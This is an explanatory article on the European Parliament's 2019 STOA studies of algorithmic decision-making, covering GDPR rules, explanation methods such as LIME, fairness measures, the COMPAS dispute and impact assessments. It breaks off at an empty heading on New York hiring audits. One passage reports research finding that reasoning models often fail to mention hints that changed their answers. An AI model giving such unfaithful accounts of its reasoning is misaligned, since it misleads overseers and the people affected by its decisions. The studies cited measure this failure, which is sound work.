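# The European Parliament's 2019 STOA studies on algorithmic decision-making and algorithmic accountability

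## The two studies and the terms they define

In March and April 2019 the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) published two studies of computer systems that make decisions about people or help others make them. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, some American courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and doctors use them to help diagnose disease. *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, by Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer (2019) of Inria, the French national research institute for the digital sciences, deals mainly with the technical side.

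The companion study, *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2019), covers rules and institutions. Its main author is Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham. His co-authors are Chris Clifton of Purdue University; Yohko Hatada of EMLS RI; Helena Webb, Menisha Patel, Caio Machado and Jack LaViolette of the University of Oxford; and Rashida Richardson and Dillon Reisman of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Both teams examined how people outside an organisation can check its decision systems and hold it responsible for them.

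### STOA and the commission

STOA is a panel of Members of the European Parliament that commissions scientific advice for their colleagues. Parliament launched it in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot and made it permanent in September 1988. The initials stand for its older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. In 2017, committees and individual Members proposed subjects, the panel of 24 Members from eight committees chose among them, and a secretariat contracted the work out to universities, institutes or consultancies, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology-assessment offices.

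According to the notice in both studies, they are background material for Members and staff, the authors alone are responsible for the content, and nothing in them represents an official position of the Parliament. Their policy options are therefore academics' advice. Their influence is hard to trace because, as EPTA concedes, legislation seldom quotes the studies behind it. A later law may resemble one of the options without being based on it.

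Eva Kaili, a Greek Member who then chaired STOA, requested both studies, according to *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?* by Mihalis Kritikos (2019), the official in charge of the two projects. The Inria work began in February 2018, according to EPTA's record of *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*. In UnBias' *Presentation of "a governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency"*, Koene's project group recalls receiving a direct request at the start of that year. The two teams presented their work at the Parliament on 25 October 2018. Castelluccia and Le Métayer gave the technical background first, and Koene's group followed. The European Parliament published the Inria study on 5 March 2019 and the Koene study on 4 April.

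Both studies are literature reviews. Koene's group searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for phrases such as "algorithmic governance", followed the citations, and added standards, government reports and journalism. Castelluccia and Le Métayer used a similar mix of sources and warned that much of the research on explaining algorithms was too recent to have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Three workshops they name on fairness and explanation started only in 2014, 2016 and 2017.

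Both studies recommend an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a documented review of a system before anyone deploys it. Their agreement on this point is less independent than it looks, because both draw on a framework that the AI Now Institute published in 2018, and Reisman helped to write both that framework and the Koene study.

### Algorithms, machine learning and decision systems

Castelluccia and Le Métayer define an algorithm as an unambiguous procedure for solving a problem or a class of problems. It applies instructions to an input and returns an output. For example, an algorithm can sort a list of numbers by repeatedly taking out the largest number left until the list is empty.

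A programmer can write such instructions by hand. In machine learning, one algorithm uses data to generate another, called a model. A bank might supply records of old loans, each labelled with whether the borrower repaid. The learning algorithm looks for patterns that separate borrowers who repaid from those who didn't, and the resulting model gives each new applicant a score. Nobody at the bank wrote the rule that produces the score, which is one reason the score can be hard to explain.

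An algorithmic decision system (ADS) is an algorithm that makes or supports decisions, together with its parameters, its context of use and any training data. The definition includes context because the same code can have very different roles. A system that helps a doctor identify a disease is semi-automatic, since the doctor still makes the diagnosis, while an automated metro is fully automatic. Koene and his co-authors similarly define an "algorithmic system" as the combination of algorithms, data and the interface process that together determine the outcome for the user. Neither definition requires machine learning, so a table of credit points that a programmer typed in by hand would also count.

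### What the GDPR required in 2019

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already regulated some algorithmic decision-making when the studies appeared in 2019. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to tell people that automated decision-making exists and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment where processing is likely to create a high risk.

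Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" occurs in Recital 71, and recitals guide the interpretation of a regulation but are not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in 2017 that no such right existed. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the phrase "meaningful information" must have some content. Castelluccia and Le Métayer leaned towards the second view, and noted that a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot learn the reasons for it. But they doubted how far the right would reach, because the word "solely" might let a bank avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve each result. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that human oversight counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

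Koene and his co-authors thought it highly unlikely that the GDPR would be enough. It covers only personal data, and Article 22 applies only to significant decisions made without meaningful human input. They also reported legal scholars' complaint that the regulation gives people some control over how companies collect and process their data but very little over what companies infer from it. For example, a loan applicant could correct a wrong income figure but could do little about the conclusions a bank drew from accurate data.

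A French law of 2016 shows that legislators could have chosen a different scope. It covers decisions that public authorities base on algorithmic processing, even if an official makes the final choice, and entitles people to learn which criteria were applied in their own case and how they were weighted. These duties do not apply to private banks.

### Showing, explaining and justifying

Writers at the time used "transparency" to mean anything from publishing source code to making a system generally less opaque. Castelluccia and Le Métayer defined it narrowly to keep three duties separate.

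*Understanding Algorithmic Decision-Making* defines transparency as making available a system's code, design documents, parameters and, if it learned from data, its training data. These need not be available to the public, so a bank that discloses them all to a single auditor under a confidentiality agreement meets the definition.

Explainability means that explanations are available, which requires information beyond the system itself. A global explanation covers the whole algorithm ("existing debt counts for more than income"), and a local one covers a single result ("two missed payments led to this refusal"). Explanations can describe how the system actually works, the logical relation between inputs and results, or the causes of a result.

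The STOA work takes its definition of accountability from the researcher Reuben Binns. Party A is accountable to party B for some conduct C if A must give B a justification for C and may face a sanction if B finds that justification inadequate. A bank that gives a refused applicant its reasons is therefore accountable to her only if it may face a sanction for bad reasons, for instance because she can take it to court. Code, explanations and proofs of non-discrimination can all serve as justification, so transparency and explainability provide evidence, but someone must still judge whether it is adequate.

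How much explanation a system needs depends on who has to act on its output. Castelluccia and Le Métayer accept that an automated metro need not be explained to the general public, because independent experts have validated and certified it. For systems that advise doctors or judges, they call explainability an absolute requirement, since a person has to interpret the result before using it. This is nearly the opposite of Article 22, whose protections no longer apply once a human takes a real part in the decision.

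### Transparency as a tool

Koene and his co-authors use "transparency" much more broadly. It can concern the code, the logic, the model, the goals, the decision variables or any other aspect that gives insight into how the algorithm performs. It can be global or local, so it includes local explanations, which the Inria authors treat separately. Koene and his co-authors consider transparency valuable only for the purpose it serves, and they list seven things that someone might ask to see. Many of their examples involve self-driving cars, but the table applies the list to a bank that scores loan applications.

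| Object | What someone might ask to see | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw data, their sources, checks for bias, updates | The old loans behind the model |
| Algorithms | Code reviews, test results, the most significant variables | A review of the scoring code |
| Goals | What the system optimises, and in what order of priority | Whether avoiding defaults outranks lending more |
| Outcomes | The effects of the system in use | Refusal and default rates for different groups |
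| Compliance | The operator's record on its transparency duties | Reports that a regulator can check |
| Influence | Whether anyone bent the process to favour an outcome | Payments from a partner whose customers score higher |
| Usage | Which personal data the system uses, for results or for training | Whether purchase history enters the score |

They then name four kinds of viewer: everyone, regulatory staff, outside forensic analysts (whose reports may be public, partly public or private), and researchers, perhaps only those from accredited organisations. The list includes people affected by a decision only as members of the public. Castelluccia and Le Métayer, by contrast, count affected people among the recipients of an explanation from the start.

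Who gets to inspect an algorithmic system matters because transparency has drawbacks. Koene and his co-authors mention the staff that regulators and companies would need, the exposure of trade secrets and personal data, easier attacks on the system, and public disputes over data that people misread or misuse. A transparency rule can also lead an organisation to choose a less suitable algorithm, which can cause serious harm if the decision is important. Castelluccia and Le Métayer add an example from lending. If a bank's model uses the number of running lease contracts as a rough sign of risk, an applicant who knows this can merge two contracts and improve her score without becoming a safer borrower. Limiting who has access reduces some of these drawbacks. For example, independent data scientists could examine training data in private and publish only their conclusions.

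### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse a woman a loan, and no employee looks at her file. In the Inria study's terms, she should receive a local, causal explanation, which gives the reasons for this refusal and preferably what she would have to change to get a different answer. The source code would help her only if she were a programmer. In the Koene study's terms, she could ask for transparency of usage, meaning the personal data that went into her score, and could read whatever the bank publishes about its goals and outcomes.

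In some places, the law at the time gave credit applicants only limited information about how lenders made decisions. Castelluccia and Le Métayer, citing Wachter and her colleagues, report that German court rulings let people learn which features a credit-scoring formula used but not how much weight each one had. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gave applicants a right to the reasons for a rejection.

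A financial regulator would receive far more. Under the Inria definitions, the bank shows the regulator the code, documents, parameters and training data, in confidence if necessary, and must also justify the system or risk a penalty. Under the Koene scheme, the regulator first decides which of the seven objects it needs. Without reading any code, it might ask for the bank's goals, refusal and default rates, and compliance reports, and compare the model's record with that of the loan officers it replaced.

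An outside analyst falls somewhere between the two. If the bank cooperates, the analyst can inspect the same files as the regulator under a confidentiality agreement, which would count as transparency in the Inria study. Koene and his co-authors also describe a test that needs much less access. The analyst submits the same loan application repeatedly, changing one factor each time, and checks whether the answer changes. This shows whether a factor such as gender affected the result, but not whether the bank may lawfully use that factor, or whether a permitted one, such as a postcode, stands in for a forbidden one.

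### Why accountability comes first

Castelluccia and Le Métayer consider accountability the most important requirement for protecting individuals. Transparency and explanations can reveal defects, but they do not make a system reliable, secure or fair. Experts often struggle to predict from source code what a program will do. A right to an explanation also relies on the person with the least time and knowledge to request the explanation, understand it and then bring a challenge. Discrimination may be visible only in the results for all applicants, which no single applicant can see. Accountability moves the burden to the operator, who must demonstrate that the system meets its requirements. Castelluccia and Le Métayer admit that accountability is no guarantee either, but they expect it to work if audits are regular, certification is rigorous and sanctions are large enough to matter.

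The ranking in the Koene study is looser. Transparency serves mainly to make accountability possible, since nobody can hold an organisation responsible for conduct they cannot see, but both are tools for achieving fairness and human rights. The study's definition of accountability also differs from Binns's, describing a governance structure in which an organisation commits itself to legal and ethical duties, demonstrates to insiders and outsiders that it has met them, and remedies its failures. The requirement to remedy failures is the useful addition, because a fine punishes the bank but may leave the applicant no better off.

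Koene's group is also more worried about how to identify party A. One company may sell the scoring code, another may sell the training data, and a third may run the service with a human who confirms each result. The group argues that accountability must rest with a legal person, and that someone has to establish the chain of responsibility leading to that person.

The studies differ most in practice on secrecy. Castelluccia and Le Métayer want transparency and explainability to be the default, as broad as possible, and any operator who restricts them to bear the burden of proof. Even a good reason, such as protecting a trade secret, would justify withholding information only from the public, not from independent reviewers. Koene and his co-authors doubt that transparency should be the default, and would tolerate opaque systems that bring social benefit at limited and demonstrable risk. If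 a bank declined to open its code, Castelluccia and Le Métayer would require it to justify the refusal, while Koene and his co-authors would first require the regulator to say what it needed the code for and whether figures on outcomes would be enough.

The second approach spares companies some pointless disclosure, but it is harder to write into a rule. An inspector can check for code, documents, parameters and training data. A general duty to be "transparent" in Koene's sense would have to specify each time what must be disclosed and to whom. Otherwise, a bank could publish its goals, keep everything else to itself and claim to have complied.

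## What can be explained and what can be tested for fairness

An inspector who has a bank's code, documents, parameters and training data may still be unable to say why its model refused a particular applicant. Koene and his co-authors attribute this to the way programmers build large modern systems from modules, each of which may be easy to understand alone. For example, one credit-scoring module might rate the applicant's payment history and another her total debt. Regular repayments on an existing loan improve her rating in the first module but can lower it in the second, because they use up income that could have gone towards the new loan. Someone reading the modules one by one can't easily tell which effect is larger.

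Machine learning makes this harder, because a reader can learn little about a model from the code that produced it. Publishing the model itself may not help much. Koene's group reproduces a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, that a computer learned for diagnosing breast cancer. Decision trees are among the simplest learned models, yet this one repeatedly uses the same few cell features at different points, with no logic that a reader can easily see. Some companies also retrain and replace their models several times a day, so each version would need a new explanation. An attacker may also be able to use a published model to work out whose records it was trained on.

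The group concludes that it is technically hard to make a system's inner workings transparent, and that a legal duty to do so could keep regulated firms from using advanced methods. It considers it feasible to make the system's behaviour transparent. An inspector can compare refusal rates across groups, or vary an application and see how the result changes. This is usually done with help from the operator, who may have to provide a test environment. The conclusion is sound, but tests of behaviour only cover the cases that somebody thought to try.

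### Three routes to an explanation

Castelluccia and Le Métayer sort explanation methods by how much access they need. A black-box method uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so it is the only option if the operator won't disclose the code. A white-box method analyses the code or model. One such technique passes a neural network's final score backwards through the layers to the inputs, giving each artificial neuron a share according to its contribution.

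The remaining route is to make the system explainable by design. A generalised additive model, for instance, has a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a doctor can look at the curve for age alone. The basic version can't represent interactions between inputs. Its designers later added interactions between some pairs of inputs, and reported that the extended model was accurate and readable when it predicted pneumonia risk.

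Both STOA studies describe LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a black-box method from 2016. It relies on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may behave simply near a single case. For a refused loan applicant, it would work like this:

1. The program invents many applications that resemble hers, with a slightly different income, debt and so on.
2. It submits them to the bank's model and records the answers.
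3. It gives each invented application a weight, which is larger the closer the application is to hers.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted answers, such as a sum in which each input counts for or against refusal. The simple model must stay close to the bank's model in this neighbourhood and be short enough to read.
5. It presents the simple model, often as a bar chart, as the explanation.

The chart describes the simple model, so it is accurate only to the extent that the simple model fits the complex one. Castelluccia and Le Métayer accept some inaccuracy as unavoidable, since a perfectly accurate account of a complex model would be as complex as the model itself. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that LIME's random sampling can make its explanations unstable, so an applicant who asked twice might get different reasons.

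### When changing one input reveals nothing

In sensitivity analysis, the simpler black-box test, an analyst resubmits an application with one factor changed. The American company behind the FICO credit score already offers consumers this kind of simulator, which estimates how paying down debt would affect their score.

Changing one input at a time fails if the reasons for a decision overlap. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has either a recent default or debts above half their income, and the applicant has both. If the tester removes only one of these, the model still refuses her because of the other. After trying each in turn, he would conclude that neither matters, although together they are the whole reason. He could find this out by removing both, but a form with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 435 pairs and more than a billion larger combinations. Koene and his co-authors acknowledge that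 nobody can test them all. They suggest borrowing techniques that researchers developed to fool models. These techniques search for the smallest change that flips a decision.

LIME can do better here because it varies several inputs at once, but its answer may still mislead. If it gives equal weight to all four combinations of A and B, the best-fitting sum assigns half a point to each. This correctly shows that both matter, but wrongly suggests that clearing one would improve the applicant's chances. If LIME instead gives much more weight to very similar applicants, those with neither A nor B count for almost nothing, and both scores shrink towards zero.

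### Do explanations match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drives the output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader. According to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), the difference matters a great deal in law because an unfaithful explanation can make biased or arbitrary decisions look principled.

How often the common methods fail depends on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. On Californian house prices, both failed a faithfulness test in 6% of cases. On wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements, LIME failed in 20% and SHAP in 26%. Income, rent and postcode are also correlated, so failure rates in lending are probably closer to the higher figures.

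Researchers also disagree about what a faithfulness test should measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared three tests. "Sufficiency" keeps only the inputs the explanation names and checks whether the model gives the same answer. "Comprehensiveness" deletes those inputs and checks whether the answer changes. "Infidelity" measures how badly the explanation predicts the effect of small changes. They proved that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

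For the applicant with both A and B, an explanation that names only A gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because A alone leads to refusal, and the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, because deleting A changes nothing. A court that asks whether the bank had an adequate ground might be content with that explanation, but an applicant who wants to know what to fix would not be. Shanklin and colleagues examined the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, and a bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons to list. They found that the legal setting justifies some of the choices in that method and leaves others open. A law that requires "faithful" explanations without specifying a test would therefore let the lender choose the test.

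The 2019 studies predate systems that write out their own reasons. Researchers test such reasons by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, the newest from early 2026, on 498 multiple-choice questions. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

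A refused applicant would probably fare worse than these figures suggest. By a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are normally all that a customer sees. The rates are also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but a routine credit decision may not be difficult enough to require it. *Position* (2026) describes a more direct check, which is to change the factor cited as decisive and see whether the answer changes too. This is sensitivity analysis again, and it can fail in the same way when reasons overlap.

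### Three measures of fairness

Even faithful explanations of individual refusals can't replace statistics on whole groups. Castelluccia and Le Métayer define several measures of fairness between groups, three of which matter most in the dispute that follows.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Probability to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of applicants who get a loan | P(loan), given the group |
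| Equal predictive value | The share of borrowers who repay | P(repays), given a loan and the group |
| Equalised odds | The share who get a loan among those who would repay, and likewise among those who would default | P(loan), given repayment or default and the group |

In practice, people accept approximate equality. For statistical parity, US employment regulators use the rule of thumb that one group's success rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Removing gender or ethnicity from the data doesn't ensure any of the three, because other inputs can stand in for them. A good average can also hide a bad result for a minority. One evaluation of commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph found that error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%, because the training data contained too few of them.

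### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is one of the commercial reoffending scores that American courts consult. Its developer, Northpointe, based it on 137 questions, none of them about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. As Koene and his co-authors recount, 61% of those whom COMPAS rated likely to reoffend were later arrested, counting minor offences such as driving with an expired licence. Only 20% of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime did so.

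The main criticism of COMPAS was racial bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it rated white people as low risk nearly twice as often as black people. After ProPublica adjusted for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely to be rated higher risk for any crime, and 77% more likely for violent crime.

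Northpointe replied that COMPAS was about 60% accurate for both races, and that similar shares of the black and white defendants it labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. ProPublica was applying equalised odds and Northpointe equal predictive value, and both sets of figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed 6,150 of the cases and found that COMPAS roughly satisfied Northpointe's measure at "high risk" thresholds of 4 or above on its ten-point scale, but failed ProPublica's at every threshold.

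She also showed why, with an identity that holds for any such score:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

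Take two groups of 1,000 people and a score with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Half reoffend (p = 0.5) | A quarter reoffend (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 350 | 175 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 150 of 500 | 75 of 750 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people in the left-hand group who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk as those in the other group. A court could lower the left-hand group's false positive rate to 10% while keeping the PPV at 0.7, but the score would then miss about 77% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 30% in the other group. The conflict disappears only if both groups have the same base rate of reoffending or prediction is perfect.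 In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

The word "recorded" matters because the data count charges, and people can commit crimes without being caught. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the gap in base rates reflects policing. The identity would still hold for the recorded figures, but equal predictive value would be weaker evidence that the score treats people alike.

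### Who chooses the measure

Castelluccia and Le Métayer conclude that experts can define fairness measures and explain their consequences, but that choosing between them is a public policy decision. Koene and his co-authors largely agree and add that operators should at least disclose that they have made a choice. They also warn that a fixed statistical standard could have unintended effects, and prefer to use the statistics to find systems that need a closer look.

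The mathematics supports them, since it shows that the measures conflict but gives no reason to prefer one. Still, what a score is used for narrows the choice of measure. Statistical parity may suit hiring, for example, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. False positives are more serious when a high-risk label brings a longer sentence than when it brings extra support. Technical work can also reduce the conflict. In the example above, raising the PPV to 0.9 and cutting the FNR to 0.1 would lower the false positive rates to 10% and about 3%, so the gap would fall from 20 percentage points to under 7. Legislators would still have to decide whether the remaining gap is acceptable, because otherwise the developer decides for them, perhaps without noticing.

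### Comparing algorithms with people

Both studies discuss whether critics should compare an algorithm with perfect fairness or with the people it would replace. Castelluccia and Le Métayer support the second comparison with a 2011 study of more than 1,000 parole rulings in Israel. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero during a session and returned to about 65% after a break. But they mention in a footnote that the journal later published a criticism and a reply. The pattern is evidence that tiredness or hunger affected the rulings only if the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. If boards tended to hear weak cases just before a break, the same pattern would appear even if the judges never got tired or hungry. The study is therefore a poor basis for claiming that an algorithm would be fairer.

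A better comparison is hard to make because a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on release only if a judge releases him. The data therefore contain no such outcome for detained defendants. Koene and his co-authors describe this as a selection problem. Lenders have it too, because they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and this makes equalised odds difficult to calculate from a bank's own records.

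The alternative to a person deciding alone is often a person deciding with an algorithm's help. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. They followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the AI was only moderately biased. Human review may therefore pass on an algorithm's bias.

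An advantage of algorithms is that a tester can give them the same case many times. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave language models identical CVs under different names. The models were more likely to hire a woman and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. A test of hiring decisions alone would have missed the difference in pay. Results from other experiments differ on which gender the models favour, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the result may depend on how the researcher frames the task and on gendered language in the job description. An employer can't assume that a result from one hiring tool applies to another.

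### Testing for bias without collecting sensitive data

To compare how a model treats different ethnic groups, a bank must know its applicants' ethnicity, which it otherwise has no reason to record. Koene and his co-authors point out that storing this data for tests exposes more people to leaks and conflicts with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest testing in a protected regulatory environment or with synthetic data. A bank can use synthetic data to check a model's output for invented applicants, but not to measure how many real applicants it rejects. Gender is easier to test because the GDPR doesn't list it among the "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, that have extra protection.

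EU law now allows more of this testing. The AI Act of 2024 already let providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, use special-category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to its recitals, bias can also arise from the way an organisation uses a system, and in tools outside the high-risk class, such as those that score applications for public permits. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

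Under the new Article 4a, the processing must be "strictly necessary", and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The organisation must also secure the data, limit their reuse and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The European Commission had proposed only "necessary". The EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026, as the National Law Review reports, and Parliament and the Council restored the stricter test.

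Article 4a permits testing but doesn't require it. A separate article obliges providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. Cuatrecasas gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services. Even with permission to test, a bank that has never asked its customers about their ethnicity must start asking to get the data, and some will decline to answer.

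## Impact assessments, audits and outside scrutiny

Both studies propose requiring operators to justify a system before using it and giving outsiders ways to check the justification. Otherwise, a bank that is allowed to test its model for ethnic bias could choose the test, judge the result itself and tell nobody.

In their STOA study, Castelluccia and Le Métayer of Inria recommend that organisations complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before deploying any algorithmic decision system, unless the system clearly has no significant effect on people's lives. A chess program in a consumer gadget, for example, would not need one. The AI Now Institute designed its AIA framework for public agencies, but Castelluccia and Le Métayer would also apply most of it to sensitive private systems.

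The assessor starts with legitimacy, because an accurate and fair system can still serve a purpose that it shouldn't. A lender would have to ask whether a score should decide who gets a loan, whether correlations in old data are a good enough basis for that decision, and whether each input is acceptable. The creditworthiness of the applicant's friends on a social network would be a doubtful input. If the system passes, the assessor measures its accuracy, fairness, privacy and security, and justifies any trade-off between them. The assessor must also check how the system works for the people who use it or are affected by it, for example whether a loan officer understands the score and whether a refused applicant can contest it.

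Castelluccia and Le Métayer want the assessment to also count the risks of not using a system, such as judges repeating errors that a good prediction might have corrected. This is reasonable, but it may favour deployment, because an operator can quote the vendor's estimate of the benefits before launch, while many of the harms will appear only in use.

### Eight steps for a public authority

The European Parliamentary Research Service study by Koene et al. describes the AI Now procedure in much more detail. The procedure starts before the authority signs a contract, when the vendor has the most reason to cooperate because it wants the business.

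1. The authority publishes its definition of an "algorithmic system", and may invite comments on it. A very broad definition would cover a spell-checker. One limited to profiles of individuals would miss software that predicts crime by location.
2. It announces the purpose, scope, intended use and timetable of each planned system. If it decides that a system needs no assessment, it records that decision in a public archive before the system goes into use.
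3. It assesses the system for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and publishes the result with a plan for reducing the harm and a summary for non-specialists.
4. It publishes a plan that lets outside researchers examine the system soon after deployment, for instance within six months, and continue to monitor it.
5. The public comments on the whole assessment.
6. The authority deals with the comments and releases a final version.
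7. It repeats the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with a lighter update if little has changed.
8. Members of the public can challenge a poor assessment, a failure to fix a known problem or a decision to skip the assessment, before an oversight body or in court.

The authority would keep a public log of which researchers get access and why. Affected communities could suggest researchers they trust, and the researchers would publish their findings, after a delay if necessary. Koene and his co-authors expect that many investigations would need only inputs, outputs and a simple description of the algorithm. They also propose writing access into the purchase contract, which would require the vendor to supply a test version, document its data, disclose known flaws and promise not to sue anyone who studies the system's effects.

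A Wisconsin case shows why such terms matter. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the court had consulted his COMPAS score, although the developer refused to reveal how it weighted the inputs. The state's Supreme Court ruled that this did not violate his right to due process. Castelluccia and Le Métayer write that the United States Supreme Court confirmed the decision, but that court only declined to hear the case. If the court system had demanded the weighting before buying the software, it would not have depended on the developer's willingness to disclose it.

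### Assessments in law

Canada's federal government has the closest working equivalent. Since 2020, departments have had to complete an online questionnaire before using an automated system to make or support an administrative decision. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as expert review, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

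Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how they will handle complaints. Legislators postponed this part of the act to December 2027.

| | Koene study's AIA | Canada's AIA | AI Act assessment |
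|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Public authorities | Federal departments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, life and health insurers |
| What the public can read | The full assessment and any decision to skip one | The completed questionnaire | A summary, for most public-sector systems |
| Public comment | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside review | Continuing access for researchers | Expert review at higher levels | None, but a regulator receives the results |

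In 2019, Castelluccia and Le Métayer criticised the GDPR's data protection impact assessments for their lack of publicity and external review. The AI Act's impact assessments have the same weakness when private companies carry them out. A bank that scores loan applicants, for example, will have to complete an assessment, but the applicants it refuses will have no right to read it.

New York City was considering the AI Now proposal when Koene's group wrote its study. The city has made slow progress in governing its own systems. In August 2026, the state comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on government use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*).

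### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam followed this kind of advice more fully than most authorities. The city built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation. The developers chose an interpretable model with 15 inputs, left out nationality and gender, tested for bias and paid outside consultants to review the work. The city also consulted a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

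The first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers gave some training cases more weight than others, and the gap largely disappeared in tests. The city then ran the model on real applications for three months in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned the model.

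A three-month pilot produces few cases in each group, so the size of the reversed bias is uncertain, but an assessment that ended at deployment would have recorded the bias as solved. The trial therefore supports the researcher access and repeated assessment that Koene's group recommends after launch more than it supports the initial paperwork. It also shows the limits of consultation, since the city ran the pilot even though the welfare council had objected to the project itself.

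### Certification and platform audits

Under certification, an authorised body would assess a system, rather than the operator. Castelluccia and Le Métayer want independent auditors, ideally with national accreditation, to do this at a price industry can afford. Each sector would have its own criteria, because medicine already has a tradition of certifying devices and other fields do not. Certification could be mandatory in areas such as justice and health care and voluntary elsewhere. They also want outsiders to test systems before deployment, even when there is no formal certificate.

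As of 2026, EU law matches this proposal better in health than in justice. Many medical devices, including devices that contain AI, need approval from an independent body, but the AI Act lets providers of systems that assist judges check their own compliance.

Koene and his co-authors point out that evaluating consumer software against a security standard takes so long that vendors often ship a later version than the one under evaluation. If a model's owner retrains it every day, the evaluated version would be out of date even sooner. One way round this is to certify the organisation and its procedures as well as the software, although a well-run organisation can still produce a biased model.

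An audit can take place at any time. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) finds that both American and European laws call for audits, often with little indication of what an auditor must do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, but this requirement doesn't cover banks or employers. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, including the duty to assess the risks its service creates for society.

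### New York's hiring audits

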